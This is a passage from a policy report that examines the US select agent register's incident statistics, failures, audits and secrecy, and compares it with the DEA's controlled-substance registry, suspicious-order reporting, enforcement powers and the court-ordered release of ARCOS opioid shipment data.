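Laboratories must report thefts, losses (failures to account for material) and releases, which include any exposure of a worker. The Federal Select Agent Program publishes yearly totals of all three, along with its inspections and penalties:

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered entities at year end | 233 | 226 | 230 |
| Inspections | 206 | 197 | 196 |
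| New corrective action plans | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Referrals for possible fines | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Matters passed to the FBI | 22 | 16 | 14 |
| Thefts reported | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Losses reported | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Releases reported | 177 | 215 | 273 |
| People refused access | 22 | 17 | 18 |
| Suspensions | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Revocations | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Unregistered laboratories sent in 190 of the 273 release reports in 2024. In a typical case, a hospital technician opens a patient's sample on an ordinary bench and learns later that it contained a select agent. Laboratories gave medical checks or treatment to 945 people that year, 876 of whom worked at unregistered sites, and nobody fell ill.

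The increase in releases since 2021 probably doesn't mean that laboratories have become more careless, because they also identified more select agents in samples, with 917 reports in 2021 and 1,484 in 2024. In each of the three years there were 18 or 19 releases for every 100 identifications.

Registered laboratories reported 83 releases in 2024, about one for every three laboratories, and 69 of their workers received medical attention. In 2023, one worker became ill after an exposure but did not infect anyone else, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. The programme says that work with select agents in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory workers since 2003 and has reportedly made nobody in the general public ill.

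Most losses seem to be errors in the records. In 2024 one laboratory found its missing material, and the Federal Select Agent Program attributed the other eight losses to poor record keeping, such as staff using up or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. It reached the same conclusion about all eight losses in 2023. These explanations are plausible, but it is hard to prove that a missing vial was destroyed.

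The absence of reported thefts over two decades is weaker evidence that the register works than it appears. A worker can steal a pathogen without changing the vial count, so a theft might go unreported. Thefts were also rare before the register existed, and a much looser system might have produced the same result.

The refusals show that the FBI's checks find people the law bars. Of the 18 people refused in 2024, seven were in the country illegally, six had serious criminal convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment and one fell under the law's mental health category. Four appealed, and all lost. The programme granted 4,210 approvals that year, or about 230 for each refusal. None of the 18 was refused over suspected terrorism, and the figures don't measure how many dangerous people decided not to apply or passed because their records were clean.

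What counts as an inspection also varies from year to year. Of the 206 inspections the Federal Select Agent Program counted for 2021, during the pandemic, only 19 took place entirely on site. Inspectors carried out 106 remotely and combined the two methods for the rest. Inspectors can check a laboratory's documents over a video call, but they can't easily search its freezers for unlisted vials.

The Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 inspection reports in 2025, and its figures imply that it made about 169 inspections, 27 fewer than in 2024. A government shutdown limited its work for 43 days that autumn. Inspectors twice found a problem so serious that they demanded immediate action. The programme did not publish what these problems were, and its annual reports do not give the number of less urgent violations.

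Suspensions and revocations are rare, which may mean that laboratories behave well or that the regulator prefers gentler methods. Both laboratories suspended in 2021 had broken the rules repeatedly. One corrected a series of inventory errors and got its registration back within the year. The other withdrew from the programme. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 entities withdrew, and the programme usually says they no longer needed select agents. That is probably true of most, but the 2021 case shows that enforcement can also end in withdrawal.

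### How the worst failures came to light

In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, after cleaning a chamber used to expose animals to airborne *Brucella*. The university was on the register and was legally required to report the infection immediately, but it told the CDC only in April 2007, after the Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group, had asked for its records under Texas law. It then emerged that three other workers had shown signs of exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever. The CDC suspended all the university's select agent work in June 2007, and the university later paid a $1 million penalty.

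The regulator already had the university's name, its list of approved staff and the right to inspect it. None of this revealed the infection, because the programme relied on the university to report it. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned in *High-Containment Laboratories* that oversight partly depended on laboratories monitoring themselves and reporting their own incidents.

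The next serious failure happened at the CDC, which runs half of the register. In June 2014 staff at one of its Atlanta laboratories treated anthrax bacteria to kill them, then passed the material to colleagues in laboratories with less protection. The treatment had not worked. Days later a worker happened to notice bacteria growing on a plate from the same batch, and the CDC had to offer medical treatment to dozens of staff. Nobody fell ill.

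In July 2014 staff found decades-old vials of smallpox in a Food and Drug Administration laboratory's storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland. The law had required every holder of a select agent to declare it since 2002, but nobody could declare vials they did not know they had. In January 2024 the select agent programme proposed a specific duty to report discoveries of select agents, according to the Federal Register. That would help the regulator respond once someone found undeclared material.

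The largest failure involved a laboratory at the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Over 12 years it sent live anthrax, which it believed was dead, to nearly 200 other laboratories around the world, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017). A private company in Maryland discovered the problem in May 2015, when it grew live bacteria from a sample it had received. The Dugway laboratory was registered, but the programme did not have to approve shipments of dead material. The regulator therefore had no record of these shipments as anthrax transfers, and some recipients held a dangerous pathogen without knowing it.

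GAO reports that a private laboratory had inadvertently sent a toxic form of ricin, a poison made from castor beans, to a Department of Homeland Security training centre several times since 2011. The department discovered the mistake in November 2016. As with the anthrax, the error was found on the recipient's side and nobody was seriously harmed.

An unlicensed laboratory in Reedley, California, was not on the register. A city code enforcement officer found it in December 2022 after noticing a garden hose running into a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. The laboratory was linked to a company that sold medical test kits. It held about 1,000 mice and thousands of containers, some labeled with the names of infectious agents, including HIV and the parasite that causes malaria.

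CDC inspectors who visited Reedley reported no sign of select agents, judging largely by the labels. A committee of the House of Representatives later criticised the agency for not testing the samples, and said that one freezer was labelled "Ebola". If the inspectors were right, the owners had no duty to register, and the case exposes a gap in the law more than a failure of the programme. If they were wrong, the regulator missed an illegal holder even after inspecting the site. In either case, the register could not have revealed the site, because it lists only people who apply.

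Routine inspections did not uncover the problem in any of these cases, but this does not prove that inspections are useless. When inspectors find a fault early, the laboratory corrects it and the public never hears about it, so the famous cases are bound to be the ones inspectors missed. Secrecy makes this bias worse because it hides the programme's successes as well as its failures.

The programme has few other ways of learning about problems. The health and agriculture departments run confidential systems through which anyone can report concerns about select agents, but these have received no more than five reports in any year since 2015. In 2021 they received one report about safety, which inspectors could not confirm.

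### What the auditors found

The early audits found basic weaknesses in security. *Summary Report on Universities' Compliance With Select Agent Regulations*, from the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covered 15 universities. Eleven had at least one weakness that could have made theft or accidental loss more likely, such as poor inventories, inadequate entry controls or missing training. HHS OIG also audited eight other entities, and the CDC later sent it documents showing that all eight cases were resolved.

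In 2008 GAO compared security at five laboratories. Three had all or nearly all the protections it looked for, because the agencies that owned or controlled them imposed requirements beyond the select agent rules. The CDC had approved the other two despite their weaker security. A laboratory could therefore meet the programme's rules and be registered without being hard to break into.

After the Dugway shipments, GAO examined how often laboratories had failed to kill pathogens before treating them as dead. The programme knew of ten such incidents between 2003 and 2015, and GAO identified 11 more in its 2016 report, *High-Containment Laboratories*. The programme had undercounted partly because its reporting form did not ask laboratories to identify this kind of accident, even though it is one of the most dangerous.

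The same audit found that the programme had referred several laboratories to investigators after such incidents, but did not refer two incidents in 2014 at laboratories within the health department, the CDC's parent. The programme had no consistent written criteria for deciding which cases to refer, so outsiders could not tell whether the two cases were less serious or whether officials had been lenient with their own department.

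In 2017 GAO examined the conflict of interest that arises because the CDC and APHIS both regulate laboratories on the register and own some of them. Under a 2012 agreement, APHIS was to lead inspections of the CDC's laboratories, but CDC inspectors still took part because they knew more about human diseases. A 2015 amendment put the CDC in charge of inspecting all laboratories owned by the Department of Agriculture. APHIS still led at least three of those inspections after the amendment, including one at its own laboratory. Its officials told GAO that they had overlooked the amendment.

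One argument for keeping the programme in the two agencies was that inspectors could ask the agencies' scientists for help with unfamiliar techniques. Another was that the CDC's half could respond quickly to emergencies such as the Dugway shipments. GAO did not recommend moving the programme, but noted that Britain gives the job to an independent health and safety agency.

GAO also heard complaints that inspectors spent too much time on the wrong things, such as hours of counting vials and checking inventories, which experts thought did little to prevent theft. Some laboratories described inspectors checking that a "Rob" in one record matched a "Robert" in another. Experts wanted inspectors to pay more attention to safety during laboratory work, because that work had caused the recent accidents. APHIS officials replied that Congress had set up the programme to deal with security, and that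 checking a lock was much easier than checking whether staff handled a pathogen safely.

The approval system also caused delays. In 2016 the CDC took between four and 224 business days to issue inspection reports and missed its 30-day target for 27% of them. Changes to a laboratory's registration could take a few weeks, or more than a year for major building work. One laboratory told GAO that it had lost a research grant while waiting over a year for permission to do the work. The programme received another application in 2019 and did not approve it until 2024.

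The inspector general judged the programme somewhat more favourably. HHS OIG's *CDC Generally Met Its Inspection Goals for the Federal Select Agent Program* (2017) covered 2013 to 2015, and its title states its main finding. The CDC inspected each laboratory at least once but missed another of its inspection goals, according to Becker's Hospital Review. GAO cites a further finding from the same audit, that the CDC could have improved its estimates of each laboratory's risk by using information it already held about whether the laboratory had previously reported losses or releases. HHS OIG's *Entities Generally Met Federal Select Agent Program Internal Inspection Requirements* (2018) found that laboratories generally met the requirements for inspecting themselves each year, and concluded that the CDC could do more to make these inspections effective.

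### Which recommendations the government carried out

The agencies eventually implemented all of GAO's recommendations from the 2016 and 2017 reports on the programme. Laboratories can now mark an accident as an "inactivation failure", meaning a process meant to kill a pathogen did not work. Since September 2017 the programme has also had written criteria for referring violations to investigators, with penalties that depend on the severity of the violation. The CDC had already recommended a trial of severity ratings in an internal review.

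In December 2017, the CDC and APHIS adopted a joint procedure under which each leads the inspections of the other's laboratories, and managers check the arrangement before and after each visit. An outside review in 2019 made eight more recommendations on independence, and a senior official told GAO that an independent board would regularly assess the remaining risks. The programme also began to schedule inspections partly based on a laboratory's past violations, its size and the agents it holds.

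The clearest measurable improvement is in how quickly inspection reports go out. All were on time in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and 88% were in 2025 despite the shutdown. It is harder to tell whether laboratories have become safer. Accident totals depend on how many laboratories report and how many samples they test, and GAO closes a recommendation when an agency takes the step GAO wanted, which doesn't show that the step worked.

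The Army's own investigation of Dugway produced 35 recommendations. By March 2018 the Defense Department had implemented 18 and was working on the other 17, but GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) found that the department likewise had no way yet to measure whether the changes were effective.

Some fixes took years. In 2016 GAO recommended that the Department of Agriculture specify which laboratory accidents staff must report to senior officials, and when. The department updated its policy in September 2020. Although it required outside laboratories to report accidents immediately, it had no equally clear rule for informing its own leaders until that update.

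### Naming the laboratories that broke the rules

In May 2015 USA Today reported, in an investigation into laboratory safety, that more than 100 American laboratories working with select agents had faced enforcement action since 2003. The regulators would not name them, citing the 2002 law. The reporters identified some by asking universities and public bodies for their own records, much as the Sunshine Project had done in Texas.

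A year later the newspaper reported that the CDC's own laboratories were among those the programme had sanctioned. In June 2016 the agency also acknowledged 34 incidents involving mishandled pathogens that it had not disclosed to congressional investigators, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The public already knew that the CDC kept dangerous pathogens in Atlanta, so concealing its violations did little to prevent theft, though it did spare the agency some embarrassment.

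The programme responded to pressure for openness by publishing totals in its first annual report, released on 30 June 2016. The CDC's *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released* (2016) presented the report as a way to improve public understanding. Daniel Sosin, acting director of the CDC's half of the programme, said in Healio's *Labs handling hazardous agents report no accidental transmissions in 2015* (2016) that the vast majority of laboratories were following the rules well. He may have been right, but the report did not help anyone find the laboratories that were not following them. GAO links the change partly to recommendations from other federal reviews, so the newspaper probably deserves only part of the credit.

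Totals can still be informative. The conservative legal group Judicial Watch used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain programme records, including a report that broke down the causes of releases. Handling a pathogen outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment caused 138 releases, and escaped animals caused four. This breakdown identifies no laboratory but would help a biosafety officer decide what to teach new staff. Judicial Watch also used the Act to get two of the yearly reports to Congress on such incidents, including the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021).

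The Federal Select Agent Program also publishes its totals late. According to the CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*, the figures for 2021 to 2024 came out eight to eleven months after the end of each year, when the oldest accidents in them were up to 23 months old.

Many laboratories told GAO that they wanted to learn from one another's accidents, but the programme did not tell them what had gone wrong elsewhere. In 2018 it agreed to share information about common violations, equipment failures and good practices. The laboratories disagreed about whether the public should know more. Some thought openness would build trust, and several complained that journalists had wrongly described their work on vaccines and treatments as "bioterror" research. Many others thought the programme already published enough.

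The confidential register has given the regulator a current list of holders, a check on each person and the power to shut a laboratory down, none of which voluntary reporting could provide. No theft has been reported, so there is no known case of a thief using the list to choose a target, though nobody can say how many would have tried if the list had been public. Secrecy was most effective at hiding the regulator's own conduct, including which laboratories it punished, which it spared and how it treated the ones it ran itself. The public learned of Texas A&M's infection through a state records law that the federal secrecy rules did not override, and of the CDC's sanctions through a newspaper.

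GAO named three laboratories that have chosen to post information about their select agent research and accidents on their websites: the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, a federal biodefence centre on the same site, and the Galveston National Laboratory in Texas. All three are so well known that keeping their location secret would not protect them much, so their example is weak evidence about small, little-known laboratories. But it suggests that prominent institutions, at least, can publish accidents without publishing the details a thief would want.

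## The US register of controlled-drug handlers: rules and record

The pathogen register covers about 230 laboratories, and their names are secret by law. The DEA's register of people and firms that handle controlled drugs had 1.7 million registrants in 2019, and their names are fairly easy to find. Doctors must put their registration number on every prescription they write for a controlled drug. The DEA is far more protective of information about what registrants buy and sell than of their names.

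### Who has to register

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 places drugs in five schedules according to their accepted medical uses, their potential for abuse and the dependence they cause. Schedule I drugs, such as heroin and LSD, have no accepted medical use in the United States. Schedule II includes oxycodone and other strong painkillers that doctors can prescribe.

Manufacturers, importers, exporters, distributors, pharmacies, prescribers and researchers must all register, but patients need not. GAO's *Drug Control* (2020) calls this a "closed system", in which registrants pass drugs only to one another until the drugs reach a patient or are destroyed. At each stage, a registrant should be able to account for the drugs.

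Most registrants are doctors, dentists, pharmacies and other practitioners. Only about 1,400 are manufacturers and distributors, so the DEA can look at them much more closely.

### How the DEA checks applicants

| Applicant | Main check before registration | Length of registration |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor or pharmacy | State licence, and the applicant's own answers about past offences and discipline | Up to three years |
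| Distributor | A DEA investigation of the business | One year |
| Researcher using Schedule I drugs | The health department's review of the scientist's qualifications and research plan | One year |

The DEA assesses a distributor on its controls against diversion, its compliance with state and local law, any drug convictions and its experience with controlled drugs. Nobody can prescribe Schedule I drugs, so researchers who use them are assessed mainly on whether the study is worth doing and whether they are competent to do it. The HALT Fentanyl Act of July 2025 sped up this process by letting scientists already registered for research with Schedule I or II drugs start some federally funded or authorised Schedule I studies 30 days after notifying the DEA.

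Doctors and pharmacies get much lighter checks. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) found that the DEA rarely investigated them before registration. If an applicant had a valid state licence and reported no past misconduct, staff approved the application without checking the answers with the state's medical or pharmacy board. Only two DEA field divisions routinely investigated pharmacy applicants. One official said that, with 1.7 million registrants, the DEA could not know who was lying unless it already had the disqualifying information. By contrast, the FBI checks the fingerprints of everyone who applies to work with select agents.

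Since June 2023, most prescribers have also had to complete eight hours of addiction training, but they only have to attest to it on the application form.

GAO's *Controlled Substances* (2016) compared about 1.4 million individual registrations from March 2014 with death records, state licensing data and law enforcement records to check for people who should not be on the register. It found 764 registrants who were potentially ineligible because they had reportedly died, had no state authority to handle controlled drugs or were in prison for drug felonies. Another 100 raised other concerns, such as an outstanding arrest warrant.

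The 764 were only about one in 1,800 registrants, but the true number was probably higher. The DEA needs Social Security numbers to identify dead registrants or past misconduct, and 40,785 people had registered with a business tax number instead. The Social Security Administration could not validate another 11,740 numbers. The DEA also had no process for rechecking a registrant's licence or criminal record after registration, unless the registrant or the state reported a problem. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General later heard that some doctors had kept prescribing opioids after losing their medical licences because the DEA did not know about the loss.

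GAO has closed all five of its recommendations as implemented, though some of the fixes were partial. Since December 2019, staff have had to check every new applicant's criminal history against two outside databases as well as the DEA's own. The DEA began receiving disciplinary records from a federation of state medical boards in December 2020, but these do not cover dentists, pharmacists or vets. Since July 2021, staff have checked the Social Security numbers of new applicants but not of existing registrants. GAO had also recommended that the DEA seek the power to require these numbers from everyone, and it closed that recommendation after the DEA discussed it with congressional staff, although Congress did not grant the power.

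### Records and inspections

Registrants must record their stock and transactions, report to the DEA and store drugs securely, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authorities Under the Controlled Substances Act to Combat the Opioid Crisis*. They must keep these records for at least two years. If they discover a theft or significant loss, they must notify the local DEA office in writing within one business day.

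At the time of the 2019 review, DEA policy was to inspect manufacturers, distributors, importers, exporters and addiction treatment programmes at least every three years. The DEA inspected new registrants in these groups within their first year. Ordinary doctors were not on this schedule, and pharmacies had only recently been added. Most registrants would therefore be inspected only if there was a complaint or other evidence of wrongdoing.

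The schedule could also distract investigators from more urgent cases. One field office ran its own operation against pharmacies that were dispensing large numbers of pills between 2013 and 2016. It persuaded pharmacies to surrender 134 registrations and began proceedings against 24. The manager told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that her superiors did not appreciate this work and just wanted the scheduled inspections done. The DEA made the schedule more flexible in September 2018.

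### What other people can see

A distributor must make a good-faith inquiry into whether a new customer has a valid registration, so the system would not work if the register were secret. The DEA runs an online tool that lets one registrant check another's registration. For years the National Technical Information Service, part of the Commerce Department, also sold copies of the register by subscription. AI developers have no similar way to check whether another developer has approved, refused or removed an applicant.

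The DEA also publishes its final decisions on contested revocations, with the registrant's name and the reasons. The pathogen programme, by contrast, refused to name the more than 100 laboratories that had faced enforcement action.

Information about transactions is harder to get. Manufacturers and distributors report their sales of the most tightly controlled drugs to a DEA database called ARCOS, which was confidential until a court opened part of it in 2019. Since February 2018, a DEA tool has used this data to show distributors how many of them supplied a particular customer over the past six months and how much each one sold. This helps a distributor spot a pharmacy that is splitting large orders between suppliers.

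The DEA doesn't routinely see who prescribes what to whom. States keep this information in their own databases. In 2019 some states gave the DEA access if it had an open investigation, others required a subpoena or search warrant, and Vermont did not let law enforcement see the data at all. Investigators found the differing rules frustrating, but the databases contain patients' medical information, which is much more sensitive than a doctor's name.

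### The duty to report suspicious orders

A distributor must have a system for spotting suspicious orders and must report them to the DEA. Under the regulations, suspicious orders include those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart substantially from a customer's normal pattern, but other warning signs count too. A pharmacy may arouse suspicion if most of its sales are controlled drugs or most of its customers pay for them in cash. After reporting a suspicious order, the distributor must either refuse to ship it or investigate and establish that the drugs are unlikely to reach illegal buyers.

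Masters Pharmaceutical, a wholesaler that supplied pharmacies across the country, shows how this duty can fail. In 2008 the DEA accused Masters of filling suspicious orders for the painkiller hydrocodone from rogue internet pharmacies without reporting them. Judge Pillard (2017) recounts in *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. DEA* that the company settled in April 2009, paying $500,000 and promising to introduce a proper monitoring system.

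In the new system, a computer program set a pharmacy's limit for each drug at its highest monthly total from the previous six months. If the pharmacy went over the limit within 30 days, ordered more often than before or departed from its usual pattern, the program held the latest order. An employee then had to call the pharmacy for an explanation, verify it independently and get a list of all the drugs the pharmacy had dispensed in the latest month. Masters was supposed to ship the order only if everything was consistent with a legitimate business.

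Employees often skipped these steps. Sometimes they deleted a held order, or reduced it until it looked normal and shipped it. One pharmacy said it ordered so much oxycodone because it served two small nursing homes, but Masters had no record of anyone asking for the homes' names. Another paid Masters $39 for oxycodone when insurers paid only $32 for it, so it was unclear how the pharmacy could make a profit lawfully. Employees repeatedly noted that they were filling orders "with reservation" but did not report these doubts to the DEA.

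In August 2013 the DEA moved to revoke Masters' registration, alleging that the company had supplied millions of doses of oxycodone to eight illegitimate pharmacies in Florida and Nevada. The administrative law judge recommended against revocation because she thought Masters only had to report orders that its staff had found likely to be diverted, and that it had failed to do so just once. The DEA's acting head disagreed because a suspicion requires much less evidence than a finding that something is likely. He counted hundreds of failures and revoked the registration.

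The D.C. Circuit (2017), a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld his decision. It ruled that an order the program held was suspicious unless Masters had dispelled the suspicion. A distributor doesn't have to investigate an order that it reports and refuses to fill, but it must investigate the order before shipping it.

Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expected the ruling to make almost all wholesalers change how they reported orders, and doubted that the extra reports would help the DEA. Their clients would have had to pay for the extra reporting, but audits did show that the DEA was making poor use of the reports it already had.

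### What the DEA did with the reports

The DEA set up a central database for suspicious orders in 2008, but field staff had no access to it until 2017, and one manager called it a "joke". Nearly a decade after its launch, the database contained reports from only eight of the roughly 1,400 manufacturers and distributors, and all eight reported to headquarters under agreements they made after breaking the rules. The other companies could lawfully send reports to their local DEA office, which had no way to add them to the database. When the DOJ Office of the Inspector General asked several field offices for these reports, staff could not find them.

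The SUPPORT Act of October 2018 required a new central database of suspicious orders. The DEA launched it a year later, and distributors that use it must say why an order is suspicious. But GAO found that distributors could still report by email, fax or phone instead. Some field offices were keeping reports on paper, so an investigator looking for information about a pharmacy might have to search several systems and ask different offices.

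Reports were also hard to compare because each distributor used its own method to decide what was suspicious. Most industry groups that GAO interviewed saw little value in sharing reports in real time. A pharmacists' association said that stopping a single order would rarely affect public health and that trends mattered more. The industry has a reason to oppose faster reporting, since it would have to pay for it, but the point about trends seems right. Filling many ordinary-looking orders from the same pharmacy can do more harm than filling one huge order.

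The DEA mostly analysed shipment data when field offices asked, though it could have looked for trends unprompted. GAO learned of only one regular analysis that used an algorithm, a quarterly comparison of an area's drug purchases with its population. GAO suggested other tests, such as comparing neighbouring areas and looking for unusual numbers of deleted transactions. The DEA also measured its own activity, such as the number of fines and inspections, but not whether this reduced diversion.

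GAO later closed all four recommendations from this review as implemented. In November 2020, the DEA proposed new definitions and clearer procedures for suspicious orders, according to No World Borders' *Controlled Substances Act*. In February 2021, the DEA introduced a system that helps investigators identify outliers and regional trends in opioid and stimulant sales. By May 2021, it had also dealt with distributors' complaints about the customer lookup tool, which originally let them check only one pharmacy at a time.

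### Revoking a registration

To revoke a registration, the DEA first issues an order to show cause, in which it states its case and cites the laws the registrant allegedly broke. The registrant has at least 30 days to respond and can request a hearing before an administrative law judge. The judge recommends a decision, but the head of the DEA makes the final one. The registrant can then challenge that decision in court, as Masters did.

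The registrant can usually keep trading during this process. Between fiscal years 2010 and 2017, the DEA's head took an average of 302 days to decide after receiving the judge's recommendation. The average had fallen to 103 days by 2017, but that figure covered only four cases. In May 2023 the DEA revoked the registration of Morris & Dickson, a Louisiana wholesaler, nearly four years after a judge had recommended it. A settlement the following year let the company stay in business.

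Revocation doesn't necessarily last, either. A former registrant can reapply the next day, and the DEA must go through a new process to refuse the application. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, one doctor lost his registration for serious misconduct, moved to another state and got a new one, even though the office that had handled the first case objected. A DEA lawyer called this "a terrible mistake". In another case, the DEA registered a dentist with a criminal record and a 25-year history of substance abuse who had already surrendered his registration twice.

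### Suspending a registration immediately

If a registrant poses an imminent danger to public health or safety, the DEA can issue an immediate suspension order. The registrant must then stop handling controlled drugs at once, before any hearing. The DEA used this power far less often after 2012:

| Fiscal year | Immediate suspension orders | Orders to show cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 38 | 65 |
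| 2011 | 59 | 65 |
| 2012 | 45 | 55 |
| 2013 | 14 | 43 |
| 2014 | 8 | 32 |
| 2015 | 5 | 62 |
| 2016 | 10 | 56 |
| 2017 | 6 | 79 |

A former senior official said that two large operations against Florida pain clinics had inflated the early figures. This explains part of the fall, since Florida accounted for 65 of the 142 suspension orders from 2010 to 2012 and only one of the 43 in the next five years. But the average for the rest of the country also fell, from about 26 orders a year to about eight.

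Another explanation is that DEA lawyers became more cautious. In February 2012 a judge temporarily blocked the suspension of Cardinal Health, a large distributor, because the DEA's initial evidence did not show him how the company posed an imminent threat. He let the suspension go ahead after seeing the rest of the evidence, but reportedly complained that the agency was cutting corners. DEA lawyers and investigators also worked badly together, which made some field staff reluctant to propose suspensions. The DEA's own explanation was that prescription numbers were falling and it was using other penalties.

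In April 2016, Congress made it harder for the DEA to suspend a registration immediately. The law already required an "imminent danger" but didn't define it. The *Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act of 2016* requires the DEA to show "a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" of death, serious injury or drug abuse without an immediate suspension. The threat must also result from the registrant's failure to meet its legal obligations. The Act also lets a registrant facing ordinary revocation proceedings submit a plan to correct its conduct, and the DEA must then consider whether to drop or postpone the case.

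The Act passed both houses by unanimous consent, but became controversial more than a year later, after reports suggested that it had weakened the DEA, according to the National Law Review. Most of the fall in suspensions happened before 2016, so the Act cannot explain it. The inspector general's office thought it was too early to judge the Act's later effects. Robert Patterson, a former acting head of the DEA, told the office's reviewers that the main difficulty was speed, because the DEA could no longer show an immediate threat if the harm had happened a year before investigators brought the case to its lawyers.

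In October 2017 four House members introduced a bill, *To repeal the amendments made to the Controlled Substances Act* (2017), that would have undone the 2016 law's changes to the Act. A Senate bill would have repealed two sections of the 2016 law, according to LegiList. Neither bill became law, and the 2016 definition was still in the U.S. Code in May 2026.

Patient groups had campaigned against repeal. The U.S. Pain Foundation argued that unchecked DEA power could have serious consequences for people with chronic pain, and that the Act still let the agency pursue "the truly bad actors". Some evidence suggests that enforcement affects lawful users. In a 2014 survey described in GAO's *Our Prescriptions for Prescription Drug Abuse* (2015), more than half of registrants said they had changed certain practices because of the possible effects of DEA enforcement. Some distributors had set stricter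 limits on pharmacies' orders, and some pharmacies reported delays in filling prescriptions. The survey doesn't show how many of the delayed prescriptions were legitimate, but a pharmacy that cannot get enough of a drug may have to turn away patients who need it.

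## What changed when US opioid shipment data became public

The DEA names the registrants it punishes, but for decades it did not publish its detailed records of what registrants bought and sold. In July 2019, after two newspapers won a court case, anyone could look up how many opioid painkillers a given pharmacy had bought over seven years, and from whom. This is the closest available test of what happens when records that only a regulator could see become public, though an imperfect one because a huge lawsuit over the same pills was under way.

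### What companies report

The DEA's sales database is called the Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System (ARCOS). About 1,100 manufacturers and distributors were reporting to it when the DOJ Office of the Inspector General published its 2019 review. Each record gives the names, addresses and registration numbers of the supplier and the buyer, the drug, the date, and the quantity in doses and grams. ARCOS tracks drugs only as far as the pharmacy, hospital or doctor, so it has no data on patients.

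Companies file ARCOS reports every quarter, by the 15th of the month after the quarter ends, under the regulation reproduced in LegalFix's *Reports to Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System (ARCOS)*. Some file monthly. The reports cover all Schedule I and II drugs and the narcotics in Schedule III, according to DEA's *Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System (ARCOS)*. Manufacturers also report a few other drugs in Schedules III and IV.

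Before 2019, DEA investigators and federal prosecutors used the shipment records to build cases, and state investigators could use reports drawn from them. The public got only quarterly totals, by weight, for areas sharing the first three digits of a postcode. Suppliers knew little more, because a company could be certain only of its own sales to a pharmacy (FDA Law Blog, 2018).

### What the DEA did with the records

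DEA staff told the inspector general's office that ARCOS was their main data tool for detecting diversion. They used it to prepare annual "targeting packages" for investigators. An official could not prepare the 2017 package until all of that year's data had arrived, sometime in 2018, so the DEA would not spot a problem that began in 2018 until 2019.

The inspector general's office blamed the wait on the mixture of monthly and quarterly filing. That can't be the whole explanation, because the last quarterly reports for 2017 were due by mid-January 2018. Late filing or slow processing probably added to it.

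ARCOS was also incomplete, omitting nine opioid compounds sold under more than 20 brand names. One was tramadol, which Florida's medical examiners had found in 949 people who died of overdoses. The database also omitted benzodiazepines, sedatives that are involved in more than 30% of opioid overdoses. When the DEA standardised reporting in the late 1970s, it focused on the drugs it considered most dangerous. By 2019, several officials wanted to widen the reporting requirement.

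These gaps do not explain the failure to stop the rise in shipments of oxycodone and hydrocodone, the two painkillers at the centre of the crisis. ARCOS covered both drugs, and the DEA held the records the whole time.

### How the counties got the records

About 1,300 public bodies, including cities, counties and Native American tribes, sued opioid manufacturers, distributors and pharmacy chains to recover the costs of the crisis. The federal courts grouped the cases before Judge Dan Polster in Ohio. The plaintiffs subpoenaed the ARCOS shipment data to show which companies had supplied which places.

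The DEA offered two years of records instead of the nine requested. It also wanted to replace company names with code numbers and towns with three-digit postcodes. After the DEA handed over summary figures, Polster ordered it to produce detailed records from 2006 to 2014 for six states, and later for the whole country. He wrote that each company's part in the crisis "can be revealed only by all of the data".

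The plaintiffs then found companies they had not known to sue and dropped others they had sued by mistake. A protective order kept the records confidential, limited their use to the lawsuit and law enforcement, and required the plaintiffs to return them to the DEA at the end. Polster told the lawyers that the media would see nothing unless there was a trial, and that he hoped there would not be one.

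### The newspapers' case

HD Media, which publishes the Charleston Gazette-Mail, asked Cabell County in West Virginia for its copy of the shipment data under the state's public records law. The Washington Post asked Summit and Cuyahoga counties in Ohio. Polster refused the requests, and his decision covered any future request to any of the 1,300 plaintiffs. The newspapers appealed, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit decided *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* on 20 June 2019.

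The DEA argued that its investigations often stay open for years, so shipments from a decade earlier can still be evidence. The companies said the records were confidential business information and that the published totals were enough to explain the crisis to the public. Earlier in the case, Polster had worried that thieves could use the data to find warehouses full of drugs, but the lawyers told him that the warehouses' locations were already public.

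The court ruled two to one that Polster had been wrong to impose a permanent ban on disclosure. The DEA and the companies had to show specific harm, and the judges thought they had offered mostly generalities. An earlier release of similar data made the decision easier. In 2016 HD Media had obtained figures from West Virginia's attorney general for every retail pharmacy in the state between 2007 and 2012. Its reporting won a Pulitzer Prize and helped prompt a House committee investigation, and neither the DEA nor the companies could point to any damage from it.

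The West Virginia reporting also undermined the argument about totals. Between 2006 and 2012, distributors sent almost 13 million doses of the two painkillers to a single pharmacy in a town with 406 residents, or about 12 a day for each of them. A pharmacy may serve people from a wide area, so the figure does not prove wrongdoing, but anyone who saw it would want an explanation. A total for a three-digit postcode area would have hidden it. Totals by weight also do not distinguish the 5 mg tablets dentists commonly prescribe from the 30 mg tablets most popular with illegal buyers.

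Judge Guy dissented. He thought Polster had reasonably let the plaintiffs see records that the press had no right to, and that the newspapers should have requested them from the DEA under the Freedom of Information Act. He also discussed an earlier case in which a man named Madel had made such a request. In that case, an appeals court accepted that releasing some ARCOS data was likely to harm companies, but a lower court later found that releasing market data more than three years old carried no such risk.

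The majority told Polster that he could still hear arguments for withholding particular records tied to current investigations. The DEA had warned that a manufacturer missing from the published data might guess that it was under investigation. The judges replied that manufacturers already had their own sales records, but this didn't really address what a company could infer from its absence from the data. A regulator that publishes an access list with some names removed would face the same problem if users could check whether they were on it.

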